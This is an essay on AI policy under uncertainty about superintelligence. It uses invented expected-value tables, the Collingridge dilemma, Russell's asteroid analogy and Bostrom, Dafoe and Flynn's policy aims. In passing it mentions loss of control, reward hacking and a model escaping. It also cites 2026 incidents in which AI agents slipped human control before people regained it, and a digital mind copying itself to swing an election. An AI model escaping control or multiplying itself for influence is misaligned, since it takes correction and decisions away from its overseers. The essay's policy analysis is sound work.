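The Council also argued that work on present risks builds the capacity to deal with later ones. In comments that MIRI collected in 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence supported this view, saying that losing control of an AI system was "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system. X, Google's experimental laboratory, thought that research on problems such as reward hacking would lead to better and safer products. A company might therefore pay for some of this work even if it isn't worried about superintelligence.

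Andrew Critch of MIRI was less confident that the skills would carry over. He observed that machine learning researchers often build something and see what happens, which suits systems whose failures do little harm but not superintelligent ones. He wanted them to learn from computer security, where people spend much of their effort trying to break into their own systems. Researchers can practise this on today's AI, so Critch's advice partly supports the Council.

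### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A safeguard costs 1 unit. It saves nothing if the fears are unfounded and 100 units if they are justified. Its expected saving is 100*p*, so it pays for itself when

100*p* > 1, or *p* > 1%

Even if two ministers agree completely about what the safeguard costs and does, the one who puts the danger at 0.5% should reject it, and the one who puts the danger at 2% should adopt it.

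The threshold is lower if the safeguard is also useful now. Suppose it saves 0.8 units when the fears are unfounded, perhaps by preventing ordinary cyberattacks. It is then worth adopting once the probability that the fears are justified exceeds about 0.2%. If its present benefit exceeds its cost, it is worth adopting at any probability, as the Council's claim requires.

| Measure | Net result if the fears are unfounded | Net result if they are justified | Worth doing when the probability is |
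|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard with no present use | −1 | +99 | Above 1% |
| Safeguard with some present use | −0.2 | +99 | Above 0.2% |
| Safeguard that already pays for itself | +0.5 | +99 | Anything |
| Drastic restriction | −30 | +70 | Above 30% |
| Race to build AGI first | +10 | −100 | Below 9% |

These figures assume that each safeguard works. If the first one had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the disaster, its expected saving would fall to 10*p* and the threshold would rise to 10%. Two people can therefore disagree about a safeguard because they differ on how likely the disaster is or on how likely the safeguard is to prevent it.

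### How much, and how soon

A government may be right to test AI models whether or not the fears are justified, but how many testing teams it should hire can depend on how likely the fears are to be justified. Suppose each team costs 1 unit a year. By finding ordinary faults, the first team saves 3 units, the second saves 1.5, and the third saves only 0.5 because the others have caught the obvious ones. If the fears are justified, the third team would also save another 20 units. The first two teams are worth hiring in any case, but the third is worth hiring only if the probability that the fears are justified is above 2.5%.

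The time that preparation takes matters too. Suppose a government puts the danger at 5% and could wait five years for conclusive evidence before buying the 1-unit safeguard. If the danger is real, there is a one-in-five chance that a late start will fail. Waiting then costs, on average,

0.05 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100) = 1.04 units

Acting at once costs 1 unit, so the choice is close. If officials could install the safeguard overnight, waiting would cost only 0.05 units and clearly be better. Two governments with the same estimate of the danger may need different policies if they disagree about how long preparation will take.

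Some steps, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be reversed. A government might accept some mistaken releases in return for wider access to AI if the worst likely result is fraud, but it might not accept even one if the model could help to start a catastrophe.

Governments with limited budgets also have to choose between policies. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, which means spreading defences across society. They consider it sturdier than keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, which depends on a single chokepoint. But money spent on repairing a hospital's software cannot also pay for an inspector in a data centre. The repairs probably do more good if AI stays under control, but if it might not, the inspector could be one of the few people able to stop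 a disaster.

### Sorting the measures

| Relation to long-term risk | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms are enough to justify the measure | Incident reports, checks on hiring software, cyber defences for hospitals, technical staff in agencies | Faulty software, discrimination and cyberattacks already hurt people |
| The right strength depends on the long-term risk | Tests before release, official access to models, containment rules, safety research | Present risks justify some of each, and loss of control would justify much more |
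| The measure makes sense only if the long-term risk is serious | A ban on superintelligence, powers to halt training, limits on how fast capabilities grow | The cost is high, and the main danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet |
| The long-term risk counts against the measure | A state programme to build AGI first, support for publishing the weights of the most capable models | The measure could bring large benefits if people keep control, and make disaster more likely if they do not |

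A power to halt a model's release needs less justification than a power to halt its training. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, that rogue actors are interested in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. That is reason enough to want a way to block some releases. A model still in training is much less likely to hurt anyone unless somebody steals it, it escapes, or its developer uses it to build something more dangerous. Better security may be enough to prevent theft, so the case for halting training rests mainly on the risk of loss of control.

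The public does not seem to separate policies that depend on fears about superintelligence from those that don't. In a poll published by the campaign behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 72% thought AI companies should be legally responsible for the harm they cause, and 69% thought superintelligence should be prohibited. Liability makes sense even if AI never becomes much more capable, while a ban depends on a view about the future. A campaign's choice of questions can influence the answers, but the similar figures suggest that voters do not regard a ban as far more extreme than liability.

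In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject drastic interventions premised on superintelligence being hard to control, arguing that they would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. But their own proposals partly depend on the forecast that AI will be ordinary. According to a reading group's summary, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they divide resilience measures into four categories. Measures in one category help however AI develops, which fits well with the claim that the right policies are the same whether or not the fears are justified. Those in another assume AI remains under human control, and a government that doubted this would have reason to avoid them.

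The proposal for a state AGI programme has the same weakness, because it makes sense only if AGI is close enough to build and safe enough to use. People who think AGI is 50 years away would see it as a waste of money, while those who fear loss of control would consider it reckless.

### The case for acting early

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, has long compared the arrival of superintelligence to a visit from aliens. He, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists used an early version in their 2014 article *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They asked whether people would just reply, "OK, call us when you get here" if a superior civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. In Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, the aliens expect to arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an automatic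 reply saying that humanity is out of the office.

Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the right time to start working on a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found in 2019 that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because the time needed to find a solution couldn't be known in advance. Russell replied to Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars that a better comparison was a plan to move humanity there without considering what people would breathe.

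Comparing superintelligence to aliens who have announced that they are coming, or to an asteroid whose path is known, is a good answer to anyone who thinks a distant danger needs no attention. The comparisons are less helpful for choosing a policy, because the probability of danger from superintelligence is in dispute. Unlike an asteroid, superintelligence will also arrive only if people build it. That gives governments more options, but some of them involve giving up benefits.

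Russell thought superintelligence might take about 80 years, so his argument did not depend on it arriving soon. The economist Robin Hanson, who quotes that estimate in his review *Russell’s Human Compatible*, understood him to be asking only for a few people to look into the problem. On that reading, Russell's 2019 argument was compatible with the Council's advice to fund long-term research and leave most other policy alone.

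The case for early rules draws more on David Collingridge, a British scholar who published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling quote his argument that people can control a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. Companies have invested in the product, customers depend on it, and both will resist change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI worsens the problem because organisations keep putting it into critical services where people may notice a fault only after it has done serious damage.

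To manage the dilemma, Collingridge advised governments to keep several technical options open, avoid depending on a few very large systems, and prefer decisions they could later correct. Following this advice would mean avoiding both irreversible releases of AI and rules that nobody can repeal. A licensing law that expired after three years unless legislators renewed it would fit his advice better than a permanent one.

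*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that the case for strong action can weaken over time even as the evidence improves. Closing a border can keep out a pandemic in its first weeks, when officials know little about the disease. A few months later they know far more, but closing the border can no longer keep the disease out. AI could follow this pattern if a dangerous system spread quickly, though officials who always acted at the first sign of trouble would also impose many unnecessary restrictions.

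### The case for waiting

*Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which appeared two months before the Council's report, describes two common arguments for delay: that AI is too young for policy, and that bad rules could hold back a useful technology. It replies that policy can also speed up or redirect a technology, and that many existing laws already affect AI. This is a fair reply to people who want no policy at all, but it doesn't answer the narrower objection that new restrictions are premature.

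Early rules can easily fit the wrong technology. In 2016 the Council thought that each use of Narrow AI needed its own methods. A licensing law based on that view might have set separate rules for translation programs, image recognition and game-playing machines, with no obvious place for a chatbot that does all three. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that early regulation of cyberspace sometimes went too far, and argues that AI mostly changes activities that existing authorities already oversee.

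Late control has also worked better than Collingridge's dilemma might suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of cars, which sold by the millions before governments made manufacturers clean up the exhaust. Regulators succeeded because they understood how the pollution caused damage. They also had time to catch up because the environment did not suddenly collapse.

In civil aviation and nuclear power, disasters were rare and hard to predict. Operators kept them rare by adding several layers of protection, and there were few enough reactors for regulators to watch closely. Advanced AI seems hard to regulate because its dangers are new and its uses are broad and poorly defined. But only a few companies can train frontier models, so officials can monitor development more easily than use. This is a reason to apply some controls before release, while few people have the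 model.

Nuclear power also shows that both carelessness and fear can do harm. Russell notes that after Chernobyl, from 1991 to 2010, the industry added capacity at about a tenth of its earlier rate. Even someone who cares only about the benefits of AI should therefore want to prevent a disaster that turns the public against it. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes about 35 early deaths and 4,000 projected cancer deaths to Chernobyl, while pollution from American coal power killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. If fear of reactors leads a country to burn more coal, more people can die than reactor accidents would have killed.

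Many proposals made in 2026 respond to things AI has already done. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee partly based its recommendations on that year's incidents with AI agents, and Trump's order followed the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model. Legislators in 2016 could hardly have written a sensible rule about agents that set up their own message board, because no such agents existed. To that extent, the Council was right to advise starting with visible risks.

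But the Council expected tackling those risks to build the capacity to handle greater ones, and by December 2026 much of that capacity still depended on companies' consent. Waiting for visible failures also works only if the early ones are small. The known incidents of 2026 were small, since people regained control each time, but this is weak evidence about what more capable systems would do.

### A policy designed for superintelligence

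*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) assumes that superintelligence will arrive this century and asks what policy should then look like. It asks which way that prospect should shift people's views from wherever they start, rather than defending one political philosophy, so a socialist and a libertarian could both learn something from the answer.

For example, giving every person alive in 2018 an income of $40,000 a year from 5% of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. That takes about six doublings, which Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence could bring fairly quickly. Someone who opposes such payments today because of their cost would have much less reason to oppose them after that much growth.

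| Aim | What it would involve | Probable value if superintelligence never comes |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Affordable techniques that make AI behave as intended | High, if they also work on ordinary AI |
| Expeditious progress | Safe AI soon enough for people now alive to benefit | High |
| Universal benefit | A share of the gains for everyone exposed to the risk | Modest, because there would be less to share |
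| Conditional stabilization | The ability to prevent a global catastrophe by drastic means, such as intensive worldwide surveillance | Negative, because it would threaten liberty for little gain |
| Speed and decisiveness | The ability to take global decisions fast, or to slow AI down until ordinary decisions can keep up | Mixed, because hasty decisions get less scrutiny |
| Adaptability | Laws and norms that people can revise as circumstances change | High |

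The last column, which is not from the paper, shows how far the claim that the right policies are the same either way could hold, even for a policy designed around superintelligence. Three of the six aims would be valuable even if the fears were unjustified. Stabilization would be the hardest to defend, because a government would be building surveillance powers against a danger that might not exist.

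Bostrom and colleagues think fairness entitles everyone to a share of the gains from AI because everyone bears the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be as exposed to a catastrophe as the engineers who caused it. Bostrom and colleagues also want protection for digital minds that might be able to suffer, and limits on how fast such minds can multiply. Without those limits, a digital citizen with a vote could win an election by making millions of copies of itself.

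Bostrom and colleagues expected the problems of superintelligence to differ in many ways from the near-term issues that dominated debate. They wrote the first version of their paper in 2016, the year Bostrom's institute told the White House that regulation over superintelligence was premature. The two positions are consistent if governments can follow ordinary policies now and change to very different ones in time. The paper gives a reason to doubt that they can, because countries typically need years or decades to agree on international rules and put them into effect, while AI might advance much faster. To be able to change in time, governments would have to draft agreements, train inspectors and create emergency powers before they needed them. Someone sure that the fears were groundless would have little reason to pay for most of that preparation, so it is probably the largest exception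 to the claim that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears are justified.
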